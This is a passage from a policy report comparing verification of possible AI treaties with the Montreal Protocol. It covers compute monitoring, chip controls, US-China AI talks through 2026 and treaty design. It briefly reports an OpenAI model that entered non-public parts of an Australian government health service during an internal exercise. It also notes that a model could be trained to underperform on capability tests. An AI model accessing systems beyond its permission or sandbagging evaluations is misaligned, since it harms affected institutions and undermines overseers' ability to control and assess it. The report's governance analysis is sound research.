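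A state could try the same thing on a larger scale. A hundred hidden sites with 16 chips each would cost about $50 million and, if they worked together perfectly, could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a week, though slow connections would waste some of that capacity. The sites would also need staff, deliveries and constant data traffic between them, which would give intelligence agencies more to find than a single site would. This offers some protection against a large secret program but not much against a small one.

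### What the chips are computing

Inspectors could find a data center without knowing what its computers are doing. The draft agreement would let companies keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish that from training new ones. The two can look alike because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt many problems and rewarding its successes. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which is similar to the computing needed to answer customers.

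Al Ramiah and colleagues list several devices that could help:

- A cap built into the chip would limit how much computing it can contribute to a run.
- An offline license would let a chip work only for a set period or amount of use before the owner needed a new code.
- A fixed set would let chips exchange data at high speed only within a small group, which would make large runs impractical.
- A registry would record who owns each chip, and sellers would check the identity of buyers.

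The registry uses familiar methods, but Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that not all the hardware devices are ready to deploy. *Verifying international agreements on AI*, a 2025 survey by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, based on security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and information from staff. It concludes that several methods together would be hard to defeat, but that many of the technologies still need to be built or thoroughly tested.

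Until someone does, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. That brings back the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors would be in the same building as a company's most valuable secrets and perhaps a government's military work. Remote checks would reveal less, but Scher and colleagues warn that an owner could probably evade them if inspectors did not know where the chips were. The owner could just not install the necessary software.

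Checking a foam factory is much easier. An official with a portable detector can test foam for CFC-11 on the spot, and the result reveals little else about the business.

### Research into better algorithms

Outsiders would find a ban on research hardest to check, because a researcher can work out a better training method on paper or try it on a few chips. The draft agreement would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and espionage. Inspectors would also examine the medium-sized training runs that remained legal, since an unfamiliar method in one would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

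Scher and colleagues find it encouraging that so few people could do this research, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments could keep track of a group that size, at least within their own borders. But the estimate assumes that people do the research, and METR's November examination of Anthropic shows that this assumption is already questionable. A small team with many AI agents might replace a large department, leaving fewer potential informants.

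A single idea can also greatly reduce the computing that AI needs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut it by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues fear that another such advance could come with little warning. They also admit that their draft agreement would fail if an entirely different kind of AI succeeded with far fewer chips. The research ban is the hardest of the draft's rules to check, and the rest of the draft depends on it.

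The biological weapons treaty, which has no inspections, is a closer precedent here than the Montreal Protocol.

### Which AI rules resemble a CFC ban?

Outsiders could check compliance with some AI rules about as easily as with a ban on CFCs, but other rules would do more to prevent loss of control.

| Rule | What outsiders can observe without consent | Compared with checking a CFC ban |
|---|---|---|
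| No new data centers above about 100 megawatts | Construction, power lines, cooling equipment | About as easy, and quicker |
| Limits on making advanced chips | A few factories and their suppliers | About as easy while so few companies make them |
| Limits on training in known data centers | That the site is running, but not what it computes | Harder; inspectors need access to the chips |
| No unmonitored clusters above 16 chips | Very little | Much harder; depends on searches and informants |
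| No research into more capable AI | Publications and changes of job | Much harder; depends mainly on informants |

Satellite images show exactly where the largest data centers are, while scientists needed years to trace the CFC-11 to a region and never traced all of it. A treaty that limited only these data centers would not require much trust. It would slow the most expensive projects, but improved algorithms would gradually let developers do the same work in smaller data centers that the treaty didn't cover.

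Treaties also differ in how much cheating they can tolerate. Illegal CFC-11 production lasted about six years, yet scientists expect it to add less than 2.5 percent to the ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere if emissions stay down. The damage was roughly proportional to the tonnage, so missing a small workshop mattered little. But if a single AI model could escape control and cause a catastrophe, one hidden cluster might be enough. Inspectors would also have far less time, because on the assumptions used here, a thousand H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days.

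## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

Between November 2024 and November 2026, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue, a channel for warnings and, at least by the American account, two principles about military decisions. They have not agreed to limit the training of AI models, so there is no such limit for either side to check.

If a shared danger is enough to bring rivals together, small steps should lead to larger concessions. Officials who compare testing methods would come to see the danger alike and then accept limits on what their companies build. Skeptics such as Koonin would expect agreement only where neither side has to give up an advantage. People who prefer to compare AI with arms control would expect crisis channels and narrow military rules to come first. All three views are consistent with modest first steps, so only a step that required one of the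 governments to give something up would clearly favor one view over the others.

### Lima, Beijing and Washington

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first agreement in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, written before the talks of September 2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

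The Lima agreement required no change in the United States' declared policy, which since 2022 had been to keep a human in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It also does not provide for inspections. Its main value was that both governments published the same commitment, which gives each a basis for complaint if the other is found to be automating its nuclear forces.

Officials had met in Geneva that May for the first talks on AI between the two governments. Brookings describes a mismatch in which the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The Geneva talks did not continue after the US administration changed in January 2025.

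President Donald Trump revived the subject in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said afterward that he and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first conversation took place in New York in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. The Chinese commerce ministry's announcement, carried in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), gives no details of what they discussed.

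Xi then visited Washington, and on 26 September both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

The White House calls the new forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the two governments are negotiating about systems that far exceed human ability. The White House says the forum's purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

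Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Two days after the summit, China's foreign ministry said it would keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations at the center of AI governance (*米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, Xinhua, 2026). The two governments therefore disagreed from the start about whether their talks should lead to wider rules.

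### November: an agenda and a military principle

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. He also expected each side to be able to alert the other directly to a serious incident. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his view that the two countries would keep competing. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development.

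Exchanging testing methods could still matter, because it could give both governments evidence that each could check for itself. But a test that finds dangerous abilities can also show a rival how to bring them out, so officials may share only the least revealing methods. Brookings researcher Kyle Chan expects cooperation to start with non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

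Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent announced on television that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him putting this in several ways, which would make quite different rules:

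- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. This could rule out a drone that picks its own targets, or a defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an operator.
- AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". This would allow both weapons in minor engagements.
- No "major military operation" should be launched without a human. A general who ordered an invasion and left every later decision to machines would comply.

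The third version would require almost no change from either army, since no government is known to want a computer to start a war on its own. The first would be a real sacrifice, because weapons that wait for a person's approval react more slowly and stop working when an enemy jams their communications. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the principle would work. Even the strictest version would be hard to verify, because a weapon looks the same from outside whether or not its software waits for approval.

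Nor would the principle apply to a company that lost control of a model in a civilian data center.

The separate dialogue session due in November may not have taken place. When a reporter asked on 8 October for the date of the dialogue's first meeting, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson referred the question to another department (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). The governments had not announced a date by 17 November, according to EconoTimes, and neither seems to have reported a session by early December. They have published no results, though officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the Shenzhen summit as the exchange.

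### Two accounts of the same meetings

The American and Chinese accounts matched closely in 2024. Since then they have diverged.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists (Bessent) | A dialogue between governments on AI |
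| Washington, September 2026 | A "super intelligence" dialogue and an incident channel | An AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Bessent) | Closer communication on AI's safety risks, and AI always under human control |

The Shenzhen accounts differ most. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work toward human control, and it mentions no agreement on military decisions. The longer Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), doesn't mention one either. In that report, Trump names "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation.

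Bessent may still be right despite the omission, since official summaries leave things out and Xi's phrase is broad enough to cover weapons. But a principle that only one side has announced is weaker than the Lima agreement, because the Chinese government could later deny having accepted it, or accept only the narrowest version.

Xi's wording also comes closer than Bessent's to addressing the problem of losing control of AI, because it applies to civilian systems too. This might mean that China takes the danger more seriously, but it might equally reflect a preference for general language that commits nobody to anything. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found a similar difference after the May summit, when Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

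### An alarm with no agreed trigger

The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but the governments have not publicly said what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel, or what the recipient of a warning should do. Before the September summit, the United States proposed a system for incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan.

That threshold could exclude the most informative events. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Few officials would call this a threat to American or Chinese security, but both governments could learn from this kind of early sign how well developers control their models.

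A lower threshold would create other problems. Officials might receive so many reports that they stopped reading them carefully, and a rival would learn something about a company's models and weaknesses from each one. As with disease outbreaks, much of the harm from a warning falls on the government that gives it. The two governments also haven't announced a reporting deadline like the 24-hour one in the International Health Regulations.

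The channel could be most useful when an AI system has already crossed a border. Suppose an American company's model broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test that went wrong. Chinese officials might take this for an attack, and a prompt warning could prevent retaliation. EconoTimes cites a similar argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Christopher LaRoche, who thinks the two countries need shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

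In a close Cold War precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. American and Chinese officials have a harder job because an AI system that is out of control may at first look like an ordinary software fault or the work of a human hacker, whereas the two Cold War powers did not have to settle what counted as a nuclear detonation.

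The two governments have also announced no cap on computing power, no inspections of data centers, and no level of capability at which developers would have to stop. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues depends on all three, or close equivalents. The governments' agreement would need at least one of these rules to resemble the Montreal Protocol or START.

### Trade, chips and the wish for results

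Concern about AI may not be the main reason for these agreements. In 2025 the two countries fought a trade war in which China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. Both governments have since tried to preserve a truce. The September summit extended the truce by two months, and its future now depends largely on a meeting between Trump and Xi in Miami in mid-December.

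The same officials handle trade and AI. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, written after the Beijing summit, calls this practical because the trade negotiators meet often and their channel is relatively stable. It also predicts that the AI talks will lean toward trade questions such as export controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that in 2024 China seemed to regard AI talks, much as it had climate talks, as part of a wider effort to stabilize relations. The American side treated the AI talks more as a way to manage a specific risk.

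Leaders also like to return from a summit with something to announce. An agreement that requires no legislation, money or inspections is easy to announce when harder negotiations have produced little. Bessent counted the military principle among the major achievements of Trump's trip but gave no specifics about the trade discussion.

Neither explanation rules out real concern about the danger. Both governments chose incidents and human control from many possible subjects. If the truce is the main cause, the AI talks should stop when it fails, but if the cause is fear of AI, the governments should protect the talks when trade relations get worse, because the danger will not have changed.

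The link to trade could eventually help with enforcement, since each country could punish cheating with tariffs, as the EU threatened to do in the steel dispute. But so far the United States has used trade restrictions to keep its lead over China and has not offered to relax them in return for limits on AI.

In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent. The United States had also signed a pact on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about that pact on 16 November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson criticized closed and exclusive blocs (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Bessent maintained that the military principle was unrelated to competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese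 models. His position is consistent, but the United States cooperated where doing so left its advantage intact, as the skeptics would predict.

### Could the talks survive a crisis?

In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China responded by canceling three kinds of military talks and suspending cooperation in five other areas, including climate change. The climate talks resumed that November, but regular military contacts took more than a year to recover. In July 2024, China suspended talks on arms control and nonproliferation because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

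These suspensions show that a common danger does not always keep rivals talking. Climate change threatened China as much after Pelosi's visit as before it, yet the Chinese government suspended climate talks to show its anger. Military talks were among the first it suspended, although armed forces most need to communicate during a crisis. It could also suspend the AI dialogue if it sees it the same way as the climate talks.

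Contacts between American and Chinese AI researchers continued through this period, which some supporters of cooperation find encouraging. Private meetings on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had begun in 2019 went on. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on more than their governments have since. They proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

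But the comparison is uneven. China could not have suspended an official AI dialogue in 2022, because none existed until 2024. The two countries' climate envoys, John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, also stayed in touch informally while their formal talks were suspended. The evidence suggests that private contacts are more durable than official ones, whatever the subject, and shows little about AI in particular.

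The Lima agreement on AI in nuclear command is better evidence, since Biden and Xi reached it four months after China suspended the arms-control talks. Both leaders apparently found the subject useful enough to discuss while the normal channel was closed. But they settled it at a summit, and it did not require the regular expert meetings that a limit on AI would need.

Contacts between researchers can help prepare an agreement by giving both governments advisers who understand the problem in the same way. But these contacts cannot commit a government to anything, and governments can restrict them. When the United States and China renewed their agreement on scientific cooperation in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, which include AI.

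An official channel, including the new one for AI, can also fail without any formal suspension if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was used for spying, the US defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined the call.

### What a few months can show

The record so far fits the arms-control view best. That view predicts steps like a warning channel, a memorandum on military communication and a principle about military decisions, and the Lima agreement is about nuclear weapons themselves. The skeptics' view fits nearly as well, because neither government has clearly given anything up. The shared-danger view can explain why the governments are talking, but its distinctive prediction, that talks will lead to limits, has not come true.

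The United States and China have hardly had time to agree on limits for AI, since only about six months separated the Beijing and Shenzhen summits. The Vienna Convention on ozone also began with research and exchanges of information, and binding limits followed two and a half years later. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first agreement to limit strategic weapons in 1972. The climate convention began in a similar way but led to much weaker results, so we cannot tell from an early stage without limits which path AI will take.

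Modest steps like these are only weak evidence for the shared-danger view, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader thinks the shared-danger view and the skeptical view are equally likely to be right. If such steps had a 90 percent chance of happening under the first view and an 80 percent chance under the second, seeing them should raise the reader's confidence in the shared-danger view only from 50 to about 53 percent.

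A step that required real sacrifice would be far more informative. Suppose the chance of inspected limits on AI training within five years is 40 percent if the shared-danger view is right and 5 percent if the skeptical view is right. Such limits would then raise a reader's confidence in the shared-danger view from 50 to about 89 percent, while five years without them would lower it to about 39 percent. The absence of limits would change the reader's confidence less because even people who believe that the danger can unite rivals do not expect it to happen quickly.

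Smaller tests may come sooner, such as whether the governments publish a threshold for alerts or whether the Chinese government confirms the military principle in its own words. An incident would be a harder test, because one government would have to decide whether to tell its main rival that an American or Chinese company had lost control of a model.

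## Which of the missing conditions could be created for AI

The Montreal Protocol initially lacked some of the conditions it needed to succeed. According to OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), few developing countries besides Mexico joined before 1990, and researchers later estimated that skin cancer would have doubled by 2100 under the original cuts. The parties overcame these problems with rules they designed themselves. Governments could try to design similar rules for AI.

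### How the ozone treaty attracted members

The parties to the Montreal Protocol stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990. By 1993 they had also agreed to stop exporting CFCs to non-members, and to stop buying refrigerators, car air conditioners and other listed products containing CFCs from them. A member could phase out CFCs gradually, but an outsider would soon lose most of its suppliers and customers. Non-members that met the protocol's limits could keep trading.

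The ban made joining self-reinforcing, because each new member left outsiders with fewer countries to trade with. Once a treaty has 150 members, an outsider has hardly any trading partners left. From 1993, members also had to count CFCs they exported to non-members as their own consumption, which gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join.

South Korea is the OECD's main example. It was making a growing share of its own CFCs and could probably have become self-sufficient, and the aid it could expect looked much smaller than the cost of switching. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty allowed for a later ban on goods made with CFCs. Korea joined in 1992. A year later, the parties' experts advised against banning goods that were made with CFCs but contained none, because detecting the traces would cost more than it was worth. The parties could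 therefore hardly have carried out that part of the threat. Korea also had other reasons to join, including technical help and public concern about the ozone layer.

The trade ban alone did not persuade India and China to join. They had nearly 40 percent of the world's people and said they would join only if rich countries helped to pay. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra costs that the treaty imposes on developing countries. It started with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million for the accession of India and China. By November 2023, contributions had reached $5 billion, according to Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the fund's committee, and decisions need a majority of each group.

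Developing countries also got ten more years to comply. This had a drawback, since China's use of CFCs and related chemicals nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994. By then, China was using more than twice as much as the European Union.

Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, argues that the payments and the trade ban depended on each other. The payments ensured that developing countries lost nothing by joining, and made it look fair for the ban to penalize those that stayed out.

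#### Tightening the limits

In 1989 the parties endorsed panels of independent experts on the science of ozone loss, its environmental effects, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals that cause it. The panels presented options and left the choice to governments. Barrett thinks the panels also encouraged invention. Once the technical experts reported that a substitute worked, the parties could phase out the old chemical, so a company that developed a substitute could expect governments to create a market for it.

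The parties can tighten the limit on a chemical that the treaty already covers through an "adjustment", which binds every member six months after adoption, without new ratification. Adding a chemical requires an "amendment", which binds only the countries that ratify it. But a member that does not ratify counts as an outsider for trade in that chemical, so the trade ban also discourages countries from refusing amendments.

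### Why the trade ban is hard to copy

Barrett gives several reasons why climate negotiators could not simply adopt the same penalty. Customs officers can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but they cannot see how much carbon dioxide a factory released when it made a piece of steel. Emissions from making two identical products in the same country may differ greatly, depending on where the electricity came from.

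A cruder penalty, such as a general tariff on countries that stay out, would avoid this problem. But it would have to be severe to work, and more severe threats are usually less believable. Countries might also dispute who had the right to decide what they owed, and retaliate. The penalty would have to apply to members that broke the rules as well as to outsiders, or countries could escape it by joining and then cheating. Governments that feared the penalty would then press for weaker rules.

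The ozone threat was believable because carrying it out would have served the members' own interests. They worried that CFC production would move to countries outside the treaty, and the ban would have prevented that. Barrett reports that they never had to impose it.

Barrett therefore recommends separate agreements for narrow sectors. For example, twelve countries produced 82 percent of the world's aluminium, and ten companies produced more than half. Rich countries could pay for cleaner smelters in poor ones, and members could agree to buy aluminium only from one another. The market for advanced AI chips is even more concentrated.

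### What could take their place for AI

#### A shared scientific assessment

AI already has two international scientific assessments. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and about 30 countries nominated experts to advise on it. The UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel in 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The panel is to publish a yearly summary of the evidence, but it cannot prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military AI.

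The main objection is that the United States supports neither the safety report nor the UN panel. *Time* magazine reported that the US government declined to back the report's 2026 edition, and in February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against the panel's membership. A panel can still do useful work without American support, but American officials can more easily dismiss its findings.

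Both bodies also lack the access to unpublished industry results that the ozone treaty's technology panel had. That panel recruited experts from industry because the newest results had not yet appeared in journals. An AI panel would need similar access to unpublished tests and unreleased models, which companies regard as trade secrets. Governments could require companies to provide it, perhaps in a secure room with rules on what the experts may publish. Governments could also promise to review their regulations whenever the panel found that a safer design worked. Developers would then have a commercial reason to look for safer designs, as chemical companies did.

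#### Agreed capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must stop or add safeguards. Finke's examples are a system that can copy itself without help and one that can carry out cyberattacks of a certain sophistication. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and several have published thresholds. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has reached them.

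*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, proposes that governments agree on red lines in advance and write them into draft treaties. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, called for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have not reached an agreement.

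Measurement is the main obstacle. The ozone treaty weights each ton of a chemical by its power to destroy ozone, so a ton of CFC-11 counts as 1 and a ton of any HCFC as 0.11 or less. This common unit let a country meet the limit for a group of chemicals by first giving up whichever was easiest to replace. AI has no such unit. A test score can change with the tools a model is allowed to use, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the test.

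Safety tests are no easier to standardize. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours in total, but no single tester defeated it on all ten test cases. When its makers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty body that relied on the first result would have certified the system as safer than it was.

#### Access to chips as the reward for joining

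Chips are the closest AI equivalent to the trade in CFCs. The Stimson Center cites a count of only 15 makers of ozone-depleting chemicals in the early days, and a single company, TSMC, makes most advanced AI chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes using this concentration to let countries import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their rules for frontier AI. The "NPT" in the title refers to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers help with civilian nuclear power to countries that forgo the bomb.

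Much of the necessary system already exists, because the United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of chips or of the machines that make them. To turn these restrictions into a reward, the United States would have to offer to relax them in return for limits on AI. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of the plan.

The pressure to join would also build differently than it did for CFCs, because a few chip-producing countries could deny outsiders almost all supplies from the start. New members would add little direct pressure, but each could help by closing a smuggling route or no longer renting its data centers to outsiders.

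China's own chip production makes withholding foreign chips less effective. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that the Chinese company Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Assuming each did 60 percent of the work of an NVIDIA H100, together they would equal 120,000 H100s. A cluster of that size could complete a training run of about 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, roughly fifty times the estimated training compute of GPT-4 and a thousand times the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. Withholding foreign chips can make AI scarcer and more expensive in China, but it cannot keep Chinese developers below that ceiling.

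Access to American chips also provides less leverage each time the United States cuts off supplies, because Chinese chipmakers gain customers. The Chinese government may prefer that outcome. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large companies to stop buying a chip that NVIDIA made specially for the Chinese market. Offering chips will not persuade the Chinese government to sign a treaty if it tells its companies to refuse them.

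Korea could probably have supplied itself with CFCs too, but it worried about losing foreign customers. Members of an AI agreement could likewise refuse to buy AI services from companies in non-member countries. They could enforce this against a large company that sells through its own website or app, but a model that anyone can download never passes through customs. Officials also could not tell whether an engineer had used a forbidden model to design a car, just as they could not tell whether a factory had cleaned a circuit board with CFCs.

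A shipment of chips, unlike money from the Multilateral Fund, also gives the recipient the means to break the agreement. Suppliers could insist that the chips stay in monitored data centers, but that brings back the problems of inspection. Chips last for years, so a recipient that cheated would feel the loss of new deliveries only slowly, unless its chips needed regular licenses to keep working.

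Chip access would work best as leverage over countries that make no advanced chips and could not start soon. It could therefore help extend a US-China agreement to other countries, but it probably could not produce that agreement.

#### Shared benefits in place of the fund

Most countries have no frontier AI to give up. They want affordable access to it, and many fear that limits would preserve the advantage of the countries that already have it. At a summit in India in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global fund to help developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. Its target would be $3 billion, which is less than three days of revenue for NVIDIA's data-center business.

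The money would thus be the easy part. The Multilateral Fund could calculate what it owed because converting a refrigerator factory has a definite cost, but nobody could calculate what a country loses by not training a more powerful model. An AI fund would do better to pay for things that can be counted, such as subsidized use of existing models, computing time for universities, or hospital software in local languages. Companies could provide much of this over the internet and withdraw it from a country that broke the agreement.

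Some governments would object to depending on foreign companies that could cut them off. India had a similar worry about the ozone treaty's technology, according to the Stimson Center. Free downloadable models also reduce the value of the offer. China needs the offer least, since it has capable models of its own. The extra $80 million helped bring in China and India in the early 1990s, but no plausible sum would compensate the Chinese or American government for giving up what it believes to be a decisive military advantage.

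#### A framework treaty that members tighten in steps

Governments could start with a framework treaty, which commits them to little, and add limits later, as they did for ozone. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization, opened a framework treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed it. But it concerns human rights and democracy, exempts national security, and does not restrict the development of frontier AI.

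An AI treaty could borrow the distinction between adjustments and amendments. Members would use an adjustment to lower an existing limit on computing power and an amendment to add a new kind of restriction, such as one on research. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly propose modular agreements, which governments could adopt one part at a time.

The ozone treaty's timetable for adjusting limits would be too slow for AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, it would fall by another 42 percent in the six months before an adjustment took effect. An AI limit left unchanged for four years, the longest the ozone parties may wait between reviews, would end up 81 times too loose. Members could schedule automatic reductions or let a technical body change the limit within bounds set in advance.

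Governments might be reluctant to give anyone that power. Parties to the ozone treaty can adopt adjustments by majority vote, although in practice they wait for consensus. The United States and China would almost certainly want a veto over a rule that could shut down their most advanced projects. Wilkinson and colleagues see a more basic obstacle, which is that the United States has no incentive to bind itself abroad because it can regulate its companies at home, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training methods. A treaty that began with research and incident reports would avoid both problems at first, but members would face them when they tried to add limits.

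### How the limits might end

Governments may also refuse to sign if they cannot see how the limits would later be eased. In a July 2026 analysis, Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap the computing power used for training, and examines when they should raise the cap. A good rule for raising it would track the danger, be easy to check, leave governments some freedom, and have worked in earlier treaties. None of the candidate rules does well on all four criteria.

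A fixed end date for the agreement is easy to check, but developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A council of experts could track the danger more closely, but governments might weigh risks differently and resent having to obey it. Members could also keep the agreement in force until they had set up a single international AI project, but any country essential to the project could then prevent the agreement from ending.

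Accident counts would be a poor basis for deciding whether to lift the cap, although they are already available. One AI incident database recorded 370 incidents in 2025, with 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. A year with few incidents under the cap would not show that more powerful systems would be safe without it. Someone who wanted the limits to continue could also cause incidents on purpose.

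Finke recommends postponing the decision, much as the Vienna Convention postponed limits on chemicals. Because AI moves faster, Finke would impose the limits at once and postpone only the rules for relaxing them:

1. The cap lasts for five years. During that time, a new organization proposes conditions for raising it, which must cover uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society.
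2. The members decide whether to accept the conditions.
3. If they cannot agree after five years, they may extend the cap for two more years or end the agreement.
4. A member may leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on the time it takes to build a data center. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement obtaining enough chips for a training run at the limit and starting to build. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so members that gave notice when construction began would be free of the cap by the time the outsider could start training. Most notice periods are longer, but New START allowed three months.

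The withdrawal clause protects members against a surprise by an outsider, but it also makes the agreement easy to leave. Because a cap on training does not stop members from building data centers, a government could finish one, give notice, and begin a huge training run four months later. To prevent this, members would have to limit large data centers too, or allow withdrawal only if an outsider was catching up. Finke would drop the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

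The five-year term has a similar weakness. Barrett argues that ozone limits encouraged investment in substitutes because companies knew the limits were permanent. If developers expect a cap on AI to lapse, they have less reason to invest in safer designs and more reason to stockpile chips. A member could also end the cap by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing an extension. The cap could instead continue until the members agreed to lift it, but fewer governments would sign.

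### Britain's Manchester Compact

The most prominent current attempt at a first step is British. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
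- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

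The second and third aims could fairly easily become rules, which would supply some of the shared evidence that AI lacks. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first aim. The published outline sets no limit on development, so the compact would resemble the Vienna Convention more than the Montreal Protocol.

The United States may oppose even that. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said in September that Washington would urge G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Canada planned to argue for more attention to safety. Days later, the G20 approved American-backed guidelines for "flexible" governance, and China accepted them, according to the newsletter Moveable Feed's *The G20 Bets On Light‑Touch AI Rules* (2026). Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead but needs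 both the United States and China on board. The compact might avoid the American objection by relying on existing institutes, though the G20 cannot force anyone to follow its agreements.

Britain is also putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports. On ozone, the United States restricted spray cans at home first, which made its manufacturers want limits abroad too. A British AI law would create less of this pressure because most frontier developers are American or Chinese, but it could show other governments that independent checks are workable.

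### What policy, research and events could supply

| Condition | What could create it | Main obstacle now |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scientific assessment | Policy | American opposition, company secrecy |
| Rewards for joining, penalties for staying out | Policy | Export controls serve to keep a lead; China makes its own chips |
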